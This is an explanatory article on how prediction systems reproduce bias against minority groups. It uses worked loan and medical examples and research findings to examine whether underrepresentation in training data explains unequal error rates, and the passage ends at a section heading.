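# How AI Systems Reproduce Bias Against Minority Groups, and What Underrepresentation in Training Data Has to Do With It

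## How a prediction system sorts people and how its errors are counted

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of a computer system to treat some groups of people systematically worse than others. Much of the research on it concerns prediction systems, which learn from records of past cases to guess something unknown about a new one, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a patient is seriously ill, or whether two photographs show the same face. Banks, hospitals, employers and police forces act on these guesses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, noted in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that biased AI can lead to discrimination, which is illegal in most jurisdictions, and that the harm often falls on marginalized people, including racial minorities. A common explanation is that the systems learned from data with too few examples of these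 people. A loan decision can illustrate most of the terms needed to test that explanation.

### From past borrowers to a decision

A bank that wants to automate its lending starts with the records of people who borrowed before. Each record is a training example made up of features and a label. The features are what the bank knew about the person when it lent the money, such as income, existing debts and past missed payments. The label is whether the person repaid or defaulted. Someone has to choose which features to use and how to define the label. One lender may count any payment ninety days late as a default, while another waits until the debt is beyond recovery. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) therefore begins with data collection in its account of how things go wrong, because this is where developers decide which population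 to sample and what to measure.

The system itself begins as a formula with adjustable numbers, for example a weight for each feature. From a borrower's features the formula produces a score between 0 and 1, which the bank reads as the probability of repayment. Training compares each score with the label and charges a penalty for the gap. If the penalty is the square of the gap, a score of 0.9 for someone who repaid costs (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and the same score for someone who defaulted costs (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. The training program then adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to lower the average penalty over all n past borrowers:

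average penalty = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In this formula, xᵢ stands for the features of borrower i, yᵢ for the label, f for the formula that makes the prediction, and ℓ for the penalty. Each borrower counts equally in the average, so a group counts in proportion to its size. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English language learners, shows this by rewriting the average as a sum over groups, with each group's average penalty multiplied by its share of the examples.

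Developers keep some records out of training and test the finished formula on them, because a formula can fit the cases it learned from and still fail on new ones. A good result on those records is evidence only about people who resemble the past borrowers. Suresh and Guttag point out that the people a system is used on may not resemble the people in its data.

The bank still needs a threshold to turn scores into decisions. Suppose a repaid loan earns it 1 unit and a default costs it 3. Lending to someone with repayment probability p then earns p − 3 × (1 − p) on average, which is zero at p = 0.75, so the bank lends to applicants who score above 0.75 and refuses those below. Raising the threshold would mean fewer bad loans but more refusals of people who would have repaid, and lowering it would do the opposite. Better predictions can reduce both kinds of mistake.

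### Counting the mistakes in two groups

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and we know whether each of them would repay it. A real bank never learns this about the people it turns away. The numbers below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| … and the bank approves | 72 | 42 |
| … but the bank refuses | 8 | 18 |
| Would default | 20 | 40 |
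| … but the bank approves | 4 | 12 |
| … and the bank refuses | 16 | 28 |
| **Base rate** | 80% | 60% |
| **False negative rate** | 8 of 80 = 10% | 18 of 60 = 30% |
| **False positive rate** | 4 of 20 = 20% | 12 of 40 = 30% |
| **Selection rate** | 76% | 54% |
| **Accuracy** | 88% | 70% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, here repayment. The false negative rate is the share of people with that outcome whom the system misses, here good borrowers whom the bank refuses. The false positive rate is the share of people without that outcome whom the system wrongly picks out, here future defaulters who get a loan. The selection rate is the share of the whole group that receives the favourable decision, rightly or wrongly. Many credit models predict default instead of repayment, which swaps the names, so refusing a good borrower is a false positive. Interpreting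 an error rate therefore requires knowing which outcome the system predicts.

Calibration concerns the scores rather than the decisions. A score is calibrated if it means the same probability of repayment in every group, so that about 80 in 100 people with a score of 0.8 repay, whether they are in Group A or Group B. The error rates in the table could come from a perfectly calibrated system. Suppose everyone the bank approved in Group A had a score of 0.95 and everyone it refused had 0.33, while the corresponding scores in Group B were 0.78 and 0.39. These are, to two decimals, the shares who would repay (72 of 76, 8 of 24, 42 of 54 and 18 of 46). Every score is then accurate and the same threshold of 0.75 applies to everybody, but the bank still refuses three in ten of Group B's good borrowers, compared with one in ten of Group A's. Group B's scores are closer together because the system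 is worse at telling which of its members will repay. Calibration therefore doesn't guarantee equal error rates, and a theorem best known from the dispute over crime prediction shows that an imperfect system generally cannot achieve both when base rates differ.

All of these counts depend on the labels being correct. If the records are systematically wrong about one group, as some medical data are, the error rates calculated from them will be wrong too.

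### Accurate overall, poor for a small group

Developers often report a single accuracy figure for everyone, which is an average weighted by group size and can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose a system assesses 2,000 applicants, 1,900 from the majority and 100 from a minority, and makes 57 mistakes about the majority and 43 about the minority. It is 95% accurate overall, but 97% accurate for the majority and 57% accurate for the minority. On a yes-or-no question, 57% is not far from guessing.

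In a 2014 essay, *How big data is unfair*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt described a social network that wants to sort user names into real and fake, using a system with an error rate of 5%. That rate may reflect unavoidable uncertainty spread over all users. But it would also be 5% if ethnic names made up a tenth of the total and the system got half of them wrong and all the rest right. Hardt compared the second case to a college that reviews most applications carefully but tosses a coin to decide those from minority applicants.

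Counting errors by group exposes the problem, but it requires knowing who belongs to which group. This is sometimes possible for race, but records of disability and sexual orientation are much rarer.

### Which groups, and worse in what sense

The United Nations declaration on minorities, adopted in 1992, covers national or ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities. Research on algorithmic fairness covers more groups. *Algorithmic Fairness*, an online textbook chapter, lists age, sex, disability, ethnic or racial origin, religion or belief, and sexual orientation as characteristics on which a system should not discriminate. Here, "minority" means a group that differs from a society's majority in race or ethnicity, language, disability or sexual orientation. These groups overlap, and their boundaries are often unclear. Women are not a minority in this sense, though some standard examples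 in the field concern them.

The system makes more mistakes about members of Group B in the table, 30 against 12, and fewer of them get a loan, 54 against 76. *Algorithmic Fairness* calls the first complaint quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system fails disproportionately for some people, as speech recognition may for users whose disability affects how clearly they speak. It calls the second allocation harm, which is an unfair distribution of opportunities, resources or information, as when a résumé filter picks some groups less often.

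A system can easily have equal error rates without equal selection rates, or the reverse. If the system had the same two error rates for Group B as for Group A, the bank would approve 54 of Group B's 60 good borrowers and 8 of its 40 bad ones, for a total of 62 loans against Group A's 76. Even a system that never erred would approve 80 people in Group A and 60 in Group B. Conversely, the bank could equalize selection by lowering the threshold for Group B alone until 76 of its members had loans, say 51 who would repay and 25 who would not. The false positive rate would then be about 63% in Group B and 20% in Group A.

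Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, rejected equal selection rates as a test of fairness for two reasons. The test would rule out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups. It would also allow a lender to choose qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages matched, which they noted can happen naturally when there is little or no training data on a group. They proposed two tests based on errors instead. "Equal opportunity" requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, which means equal false negative rates. "Equalized odds" also requires equal false positive rates.

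Tests based on errors can also miss unfairness that is already reflected in the base rates. A group's lower base rate may result from past injustice, such as lower wages or more expensive credit, and a system that predicts it accurately will pass the disadvantage on. Having too few training examples can affect who gets a loan only by making the system less accurate, so it can explain only the part of a gap that comes from errors. In the table, giving Group B the error rates of Group A would raise its selection rate from 54% to 62%, closing 8 points of the 22-point gap. The other 14 points come from the difference in base rates, which better predictions would not change.

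### The argument from underrepresentation

The common explanation can now be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. The training data underrepresent the group.
2. The system therefore makes more errors about its members.
3. Those errors become worse decisions for them.
4. More data on the group would reduce the harm.

*How big data is unfair* is an early account of how a shortage of data can put minorities at a disadvantage. Predictions generally improve with more examples, and by definition "there is always proportionately less data available about minorities." Models of minorities therefore tend to be worse than models of the general population, and automated decisions tend to favour the dominant groups. Hardt noted that this happens only when the pattern learned from the majority does not carry over to the minority, a condition that later accounts often omit. If the two groups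 are alike in everything that matters for the prediction, examples from one improve predictions for the other.

The argument has since entered official reports and law. Ashwini K.P. (2024), in *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance*, a report to the UN Human Rights Council by its Special Rapporteur on racism, warned that insufficient training data may lead to systematically discriminatory predictions about groups that the data leave out or underrepresent. The report also identifies historically biased data and poor design choices as problems. European law goes further and imposes a duty on developers. Under the AI Act, in the amended text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data used to train and test high-risk systems must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The data must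 also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the developer intends to use the system, and developers must identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, find the same view in popular books, the field's founding papers and technical standards.

Supporters of this argument interpret it differently, particularly its last two steps. In Hardt's essay, the majority's advantage is greater accuracy, so more errors mean worse treatment almost by definition. The link is less clear for loans. Of the 30 mistakes about Group B, 18 deny credit to people who would have repaid it, and 12 grant loans to people who will default. Whether those 12 people are worse off depends on how default affects them.

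Researchers disagree about the remedy. *Algorithmic Fairness* describes underrepresentation as relatively easy to solve by collecting more data, though collection raises concerns about privacy and about burdening people who are already marginalized. Hardt thought the disparity was rather difficult to correct, because any technique that produces a better model from fewer examples would also improve predictions for the majority.

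The premises also need separate evidence, as Suresh and Guttag illustrate with a hypothetical example of two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She adds images of women until the sexes are equally represented, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a program that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He also adds many more women to his data, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by human assessors who marked women down, and the new examples have the same kind of ratings.

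## What it means for a group to be underrepresented

Whether training data underrepresent a group depends on what counts as representing that group, and statisticians have argued about representation for more than a century. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed surveying part of a population instead of all of it, if that part was an "approximate miniature" of the whole. Some colleagues thought the idea dangerous. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word "representative" from that debate to the present and find that it can mean typical, proportionate, inclusive or accurate. They advise using the word sparingly, and seldom without saying in what respect the data are representative.

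### Proportion, coverage or results

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses the most familiar definition, under which a sample represents a population if it has the key characteristics in similar proportions. It adds that nobody can demonstrate this when the population's make-up is unknown, as it often is for sexual orientation and some disabilities.

In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguish "reflection", which means matching a population's proportions, from "coverage", which means including its full variety regardless of the size of each group. They reviewed 108 papers that introduced new datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. About 61% appealed to coverage, 14% appealed to reflection, and 9% called their data representative without giving a reason. The two aims conflict because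 covering small groups well usually means giving them more than their proportional share of the data.

Other authors define the term by how well the resulting system works. Ceccon and colleagues call a dataset representative if it can support an accurate system for the population in question. Suresh and Guttag use "representation bias" for cases where the data underrepresent part of the population and the system then fails to work well for it. These definitions are reasonable for an engineer, but under them a group counts as underrepresented only if the system serves it badly, which makes the second premise of the argument true by definition. Testing the argument requires a way to identify a shortage before looking at the errors. The law does not supply one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes the legal uncertainty around the AI Act's phrase "sufficiently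 representative".

### Six kinds of shortage

A group is most plainly underrepresented when its share of the data is smaller than its share of the population. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs widely used to train image-recognition systems, took about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, although more than a third of the world's people live in China and India. Suresh and Guttag cite research in which systems trained on ImageNet did worse at recognizing, for example, a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. Developers can correct the share by collecting more pictures from these countries or by giving the existing ones more weight in training, but extra weight adds no information about what Indian weddings look like.

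A group can also be underrepresented when it has its full share of a dataset, if the dataset is too small. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained a language model to mark answers to a California science test, in which about 15% of students were still learning English. They kept the natural mix of students but varied the amount of data. Median accuracy was 93% on questions that about 30,000 English learners had answered, 82% on questions with about 1,000 and 76% on those with about 200. These figures cover all students, not just English learners, and the questions also differed. But the learners' share changed little, so it cannot explain much of the fall. More examples are needed in this case, even if the group's share stays the same.

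Some shortages appear only when categories are combined. A set of 1,000 photographs might include 500 women and 200 Black people but only 20 Black women. In the California test, *BRIDGE the Gap* reports, learners wrote about 14% of the answers, but top-scoring answers by learners made up less than 1%, even though top-scoring answers were plentiful overall. On five questions, the scoring system widened the gap in top marks between learners and other students by 3% to 9%. Recruiting more learners would fix the shortage slowly, because fewer than 4% of their answers to a typical question earned top marks, so 1,000 new answers would include about 38 top-scoring ones. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard split census data by three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories, which gave them 54 groups to fill.

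A group can have many people in a dataset and still be poorly represented because their records are incomplete. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, studied 134,513 volunteers in All of Us, a US research programme that links medical records to surveys. More than half had delayed care or worried about affording it in the previous year, and these volunteers were more often Black or Hispanic than the rest. Their records left out an average of 2.0 conditions they said they had, compared with 1.7 for people without such trouble. A system that predicted new diabetes cases from the records missed 42% of cases among people with cost problems and 34% among people with no access problems. When the researchers added the volunteers' own accounts of their conditions to the system's inputs, the miss rate for people with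 cost problems fell to 31%. Adding more patients with equally incomplete records would not have supplied that information. The researchers could not verify the diabetes diagnoses, so the true miss rates may differ.

Sometimes the records are adequate but omit the trait that defines the group. *Assessing the capture of sociodemographic information in electronic medical records* found race in 1.4% of clinic patients' records and sexual orientation in 2.5%. Gay patients in such data contribute to training like anyone else, but nobody can count the system's errors about them. Adding more patients does not help unless someone asks about the trait and records the answer, at least for a sample large enough to test on.

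Finally, a group may be missing from the test data, which hides a failure without causing it. Suresh and Guttag cite two standard face datasets, Adience and IJB-A, in which darker-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images. Even frequent mistakes on so small a share barely lower a system's overall accuracy. When developers set aside part of a modest dataset for testing, very few members of a small group end up in the test set. On the smaller California questions, an ordinary split would leave three or fewer top-scoring learners there, and with three people the measured error rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. A larger test sample and separate results for each group help reveal these failures, though neither improves the predictions.

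### Three hard cases

A group that is represented in proportion to its share of the population may still have too few people in the training data for a model to learn from. A group that makes up 1% of both has 20,000 people in a dataset of 2 million, but only 200 in a dataset of 20,000. The 2021 version of Suresh and Guttag's paper, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, gives the example of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. Even if the sample were perfectly representative, predictions would probably be less reliable for the pregnant adults.

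It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trained a simple formula to predict income from a proportional sample of about 31,000 Californians. At 0.9% of the population, Native Americans would have numbered about 280. They also trained it on a sample of the same size that favoured people who were unlike most others in the data. This reduced a measure of how far predictions differed between White and Native American people with the same actual income by about 40%, but raised the average squared error across everyone by 5%. The result may support departing from proportional sampling, but small numbers do not seem to have been the main problem, because the measure barely changed when they used five times as much proportional data, with roughly 1,400 Native Americans. The measure is also not an error rate, so predictions for Native Americans may have become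 more accurate, or only more like those for White people.

A group can be overrepresented in data and still be harmed. Suresh and Guttag imagine a factory whose managers watch some workers more closely than others. Suppose two teams of equal size each make 20 mistakes per 1,000 items, but inspectors check every item from the first team and a quarter of the items from the second. The records will show 20 mistakes for the first team and about 5 for the second. A system trained on these records will wrongly rate the first team as four times as careless, and managers who believe it will watch that team even more closely. Collecting more records in the same way would make the false conclusion seem better supported. Inspecting both teams equally, or dividing each team's recorded mistakes by the number of its items checked, would correct the error. Arrest records pose the same problem in policing.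 *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) treats "oversurveillance" as a fault in data separate from underrepresentation.

A group may also be absent from the training data and suffer little or no harm, if the pattern learned from everyone else holds for it too. Guo and colleagues trained one version of their scoring system on no language learners, then tested whether it widened the gap that human markers had left by giving learners lower scores on average. On questions with the most data, the median gap was 0.54 points out of 2 for the human markers and 0.55 for the system. With about 1,000 learners per question the figures were 0.33 and 0.34, and with about 200 they were 0.49 and 0.43. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with so few questions the analysis could have missed a real one.

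Training on learners alone was worse. With about 200 answers per question, the system trained this way marked 54% of all answers correctly, against 74% for the one trained without learners. This is probably because so few learners earn top marks that the training data had almost no examples of a top answer. However, the results for training without learners are averages, and a group can look unharmed on average while some of its members are harmed. *BRIDGE the Gap* used the same state test and found that the best learners lost marks even when the training data included learners. Ceccon and colleagues have since removed groups from several other datasets, and also conclude that absence does less damage than people commonly assume.

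### How people go missing

Many datasets are by-products of a service, so they leave out people who do not get it. Medical data on an infectious disease may cover only patients judged ill enough to test. Data from smartphone apps underrepresent poorer and older people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. In both cases, the missing people probably differ from the members of their group who are in the data. Adding more patients who can already see a doctor would increase the group's numbers but still leave out those who cannot.

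Groups are also often underrepresented because researchers collect data where it is convenient. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a review of clinical AI studies in the United States in which 71% drew patients from at least one of three states, California, Massachusetts and New York, while 34 states contributed no patients. People may also use a system in a place or time that its data didn't cover. Suresh and Guttag note that data from Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later.

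Other people are in the data but withhold the trait that would identify them as members of the group. *Recording of wider determinants of health in UK primary care* cites an estimate that only half of gay patients, and a smaller share of bisexual patients, have told their family doctor about their orientation. Fear of discrimination is one reason. Better forms may not be enough. *Capturing sexual orientation and gender identity information in electronic medical records* describes a hospital that asked patients for this information, mostly through an online portal, and got answers from 5% of 272,672 people.

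Researchers and governments also remove people or traits deliberately. The public took *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, as a portrait of America, but the study left the town's Black residents out of its results, as Chasalow and Levy recount. According to the Williams Institute's *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (2026), 360 US federal data collections dropped at least one question on sexual orientation or gender identity in the year to January 2026. Most of the cuts concerned gender identity, but at least 60 collections dropped sexual orientation. Filters used to clean web text can similarly remove writing by minorities.

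### Wrong labels, proxies and other faults

Underrepresentation and label bias are easy to confuse because both are faults in data about a group. Ceccon and colleagues distinguish them by how each is produced. They create underrepresentation by deleting a fraction of the group's records, and label bias by keeping the records but changing a fraction of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones.

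The loan example shows the difference. Suppose 600 of 1,000 past borrowers from Group B repaid. Deleting nine in ten records at random leaves about 100 borrowers, of whom about 60 repaid. The system has less to learn from, but the repayment rate is still about 60%. If all 1,000 records are kept but 30% of the repayers are wrongly marked as defaulters, 180 repayers are miscounted and the recorded rate falls to 42%. A million more records with the same fault would still give 42%, with greater confidence.

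A proxy, such as a postcode, can reveal who belongs to Group B even when no records are missing or false. Ceccon and colleagues measure how strong proxies are by training a second system to predict group membership from the other features. Proxies matter here because they allow false labels to harm a particular group. If the bank hides group membership but leaves the postcode in, the system can still associate the false 42% with Group B. The system would spread the error over all borrowers if no feature distinguished the group.

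Suresh and Guttag created their taxonomy in 2019 because they thought "biased data" was too vague an explanation to suggest a solution. They sorted the sources of harm by the stage at which each enters, from the state of the world to the use of the finished system. The original version has six categories, and the 2021 version has seven.

| Source of harm | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe is unequal | Image searches for "CEO" return mostly men; women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018 |
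| Representation bias | Developers have too few examples of some people | ImageNet has few pictures from India |
| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a worse measure for one group | Doctors more often miss women's illnesses when reported pain is a symptom |
| Aggregation bias | One formula serves groups for whom the same feature means different things | Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose diabetes, differ by ethnicity |
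| Evaluation bias | The test data or the measure of success hides failures | Face collections contain few darker-skinned women |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its intended purpose | Judges use a reoffending score to set the length of a sentence |

Collecting data on more people changes who is in the data but not what is recorded about them, so it helped only one of Suresh and Guttag's two engineers. Aggregation bias can harm a group that has as many examples as any other, because a single formula for everyone may fit no group well. The categories can also overlap. In the diabetes study by Zink and colleagues, a missing diagnosis was a poor record when the system used it as a feature, and would have been a wrong label if the diagnosis was diabetes itself.

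## Why few examples can mean more errors

The second premise of the argument is that a system makes more errors about a group when the training data contain too few examples of it. Part of the reason is that each group counts in proportion to its size in the average penalty that training minimizes:

average penalty = Σ (n_g / n) × (average penalty in group g)

where n_g is the number of examples from group g and n is the total. *BRIDGE the Gap* shows that the same weights apply to every adjustment the training program makes to the model. Each adjustment is an average of the ones that would suit each group alone, weighted by the groups' shares. A group with 5% of the examples therefore supplies 5% of the pull on the model, if errors about each group pull equally hard. This does no harm when one rule suits everyone. When the groups need different rules, the model mostly follows the majority's.

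### One cutoff for two groups

In an invented example, the level of a blood marker is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among patients. Majority patients have a disease exactly when their level is above 60, and minority patients exactly when theirs is above 50. A hospital has the records of 950 majority patients and 50 minority patients, and wants a single cutoff for everybody.

| Cutoff | Errors among 950 majority patients | Errors among 50 minority patients | Total |
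|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| 55 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A cutoff of 60 produces the fewest errors. Lowering it by one point would, on average, correct half an error in the minority and create 9.5 in the majority. At 60 the system is 99.5% accurate overall, but it misclassifies five minority patients, or 10% of the minority. All five are sick, so the system misses a fifth of the minority's 25 sick patients.

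More records in the same proportions would not help. With 9,500 majority patients and 500 minority patients, the best single cutoff is still 60. A somewhat larger minority share would not help either, because 60 remains the best cutoff until the minority makes up half of the data. Beyond that point, the best cutoff jumps to 50, and the 10% error falls on the majority instead. With other penalties, the best cutoff shifts gradually as the minority share grows. If the penalty were the squared distance between the cutoff and the one each patient's group needs, the best single cutoff at a 5% minority share would be 59.5, a twentieth of the way from the majority's cutoff to the minority's.

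Now suppose the hospital uses a separate cutoff for each group. The 10% error disappears, but the hospital must find the minority's cutoff from only 50 patients. On average, the nearest healthy patient is about 2 points below the true cutoff and the nearest sick patient about 2 points above it. Both distances vary by chance, so a cutoff halfway between these two patients misses the true one by about 1 point, and about 1% of minority patients get the wrong diagnosis. In general, the expected error for a group of m patients is about 1/(2m), which is about 0.05% for the majority's 950 patients.

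In the example, forcing one rule on groups that need different ones caused the 10% error, and estimating a rule from a small sample caused the 1% error. Separate rules remove the first kind of error but can increase the second. If the correct cutoff were 60 in both groups, a separate minority cutoff would raise the minority's error from about 0.05% to 1%, because the hospital would be ignoring 950 relevant patients. Chen, Johansson and Sontag saw something similar in preliminary tests for *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), where using separate models for each group raised both groups' error rates. But *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), a mathematical study of a standard type of linear model, concludes that one model for everyone can produce a larger gap than separate models would, even when the groups are equal in size.

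*How big data is unfair* points out that separate rules would also require the developer to know each person's group, which some people would find objectionable in itself. But the essay's example of sorting real user names from fake ones shows why a single rule can fail. A rare name is often a sign of a fake profile among white Americans, but it is ordinary in some ethnic groups, where names are much more diverse.

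### Bias, variance and noise

Real systems have many features and no known correct cutoff, so it is harder to tell why they err. Chen and colleagues split a group's error rate into parts that can be traced to different causes. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same population, and training a model on each. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction from the available features. Bias is the error that arises when the prediction most of the models make differs from the best possible one. Variance measures how often a single model departs from what most of them predict. ("Bias" has its statistical meaning here and need not involve prejudice.) For two groups, 0 and 1,

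error in group a = noiseₐ + biasₐ + varianceₐ

gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions, the sum needs a correction. When most of the models are wrong about a person, a model that predicts differently is right, so the difference counts as negative variance. The noise term needs a similar adjustment.

In the hospital example, the 10% error from the shared cutoff is bias and the 1% error from the separate cutoff is variance. There is no noise, because the marker determines exactly who is sick. Noise would appear if the disease also depended on a gene that the hospital didn't test for.

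More examples from the same population reduce variance but not noise, because reducing noise requires new features. They also do little to reduce bias if the model is too simple to fit both groups, in which case a more flexible model is needed. Adding examples from the minority alone can move bias from one group to another, as happens when the best shared cutoff jumps from 60 to 50. Chen and colleagues therefore expect a group's error to follow the curve αn^(−β) + δ as its number of examples n grows. The first term shrinks towards zero, and δ is a floor made up of noise and any remaining bias. If two groups have different floors, a gap will remain however much data the developer collects. Chen and colleagues also proved that when noise differs between groups, no model can eliminate the expected gap without new information or added bias or variance. Adding bias or variance means predicting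 less well than the features allow.

They tried the method on three prediction tasks. One used US census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. At first the model missed high earners more often among women than among men, but increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this gap by 40%. The fitted curves implied that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. The remaining gaps may come partly from information the census records lack. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, which suggests that the census categories predict managers' pay better for men than for women.

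Yet the same model made fewer errors about women overall, although women made up only about a third of the records. The estimated noise was lower for women (4 to 7%, against 10 to 19% for men), probably because fewer of them earned more than $50,000 and their incomes were easier to guess. A group's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to its error rate when some groups are harder to predict than others.

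Chen and colleagues used notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston to predict who would die in hospital. The error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the total, and highest for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". White patients, who made up 71%, fell in between. More training data lowered the error for every group and narrowed some of the gaps between groups. But among cancer patients, the error still ranged from 12% to 30% depending on ethnicity.

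The third task, predicting book ratings from the text of reviews, gives the strongest argument for collecting more data. The average squared error was 0.36 for reviews of books by women and 0.22 for reviews of books by men. Chen and colleagues estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented sex might eliminate the difference.

### How errors fall as a group grows

The curve αn^(−β) + δ counts only a group's own examples, but examples from other groups can help too. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added a term for them:

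error in group g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

The first term depends on the number of examples from the group, n_g, and the second on the total, n. The constants σ_g and τ_g set how much each kind of data matters, the exponents p and q set how quickly each term shrinks as examples are added, and δ_g is again a floor. Suppose education affects income in the same way in two regions, but everyone in one region earns less. Examples from both regions help a model learn the effect of education, but only examples from the poorer region help it learn how much lower wages are there. If σ_g is zero, examples from any group are equally useful, so the group's share of the data does not matter, while if τ_g is zero, only the group's own examples help.

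Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets by training models on samples of different sizes and compositions. The importance of a group's own examples varied enormously:

- In a test that sorted photographs by whether the subject moves by air or by land, the groups were animals and vehicles. Pictures of vehicles did almost nothing for accuracy on animals. Ten times as many animal pictures cut the first term by about two thirds.
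- In a test that identified malignant skin lesions, images of younger patients did little for those aged 55 and over. Ten times as many images of the older patients cut the first term by 37%.
- In the census income data, ten times as many women cut the first term by only about 4%. The total number of people mattered much more.

These figures are calculated from the fitted exponents. They describe broad patterns at best, because quite different constants could fit the same results. In one trial, Rolf and colleagues used 5,000 book reviews to decide how to split a further sample of 40,000 between two genres, aiming to minimize the larger of the two genres' errors. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that such fits were also unstable in later experiments,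 and that models performed equally well on some groups whatever their share of the data.

The formula implies that even a developer who cares only about overall accuracy should sample small groups at more than their share of the population. If σ_g and p are the same for every group, the sample that minimizes total error gives each group a share proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). A group that makes up 5% of the population should then supply about 12% of the examples if p = 0.5, and about 19% if p = 1. The reason is that extra examples bring diminishing returns. The thousandth example from a small group improves predictions more than the twenty-thousandth from a large one, by enough to outweigh the small group's lower weight in the total. A developer therefore cannot justify the shortage of minorities in most datasets by pointing to overall accuracy. However,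 the fitted exponents often differed between groups, so the exact shares are only illustrative.

Developers who look only at overall accuracy may also miss the problem. In the experiments, total error barely changed over a wide range of group proportions, while the error for individual groups changed considerably. Total error rose sharply only near the extremes, for example when animals made up less than 10% of the photographs, or patients aged 55 and over less than 20% of the skin images.

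More data can even make predictions worse. The largest source of the skin images, a study called SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. When Rolf and colleagues left SONIC out of training, the system became more accurate on images from the other sources. Its chance of scoring a malignant lesion higher than a benign one rose from 89.0% to 90.5%. The formula can't account for this result, because under it extra data from any source never makes predictions worse.

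### A controlled test with chest X-rays

In most real datasets, a group with few examples also differs from the majority in age, illness or the quality of its records, so a higher error rate could come from any of these differences. A controlled experiment can change the group's share of the data and hold the rest constant. The best-known example is Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. It concerns women, but its question applies to any group with few examples in the data.

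The researchers used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, which a US government institute had labelled for 14 conditions such as pneumonia and hernia. They trained neural networks on sets of images in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% came from female patients. Every set had the same number of images, and the male and female images included equal numbers of cases of each disease, so differences in dataset size or disease frequency could not explain the results. They then tested each network on men and women separately, and repeated the experiment 20 times with different random divisions of the images. They also used two other types of network and a second collection of 224,316 X-rays to check that the result did not depend on one network design or one hospital's data.

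Networks trained on images of only one sex did consistently worse on the other. Less extreme imbalances had a similar but smaller effect. When one sex supplied a quarter of the images, average accuracy across the 14 diseases was significantly lower for that sex than with an equal mix, even though a quarter still meant thousands of images.

More unexpectedly, training on the equal mix worked about as well for women as training on women alone, and about as well for men as training on men alone. Replacing half of the women's images with men's therefore did not measurably worsen the results for women. In terms of Rolf's formula, the networks needed a certain number of images of women to learn what was particular to them, and beyond that number images of men were just as useful. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the losses to structural differences between male and female chests, which change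 how the images look.

The experiment is good evidence that a shortage of examples can cause errors, because it was designed to change nothing else in the training data. It does not show that shortages explain most of the gaps in existing systems. A later reanalysis, *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023), also found that the sex ratio affected accuracy, strongly for some diseases. For other diseases, accuracy was lower for one sex even when all the training images came from that sex. Evidence from existing datasets is also mixed. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports lower accuracy for the youngest and oldest patients, who are scarce in the data. Those patients also tend to have different diseases from the middle-aged, so scarcity may not be the cause.

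### When badly served people leave

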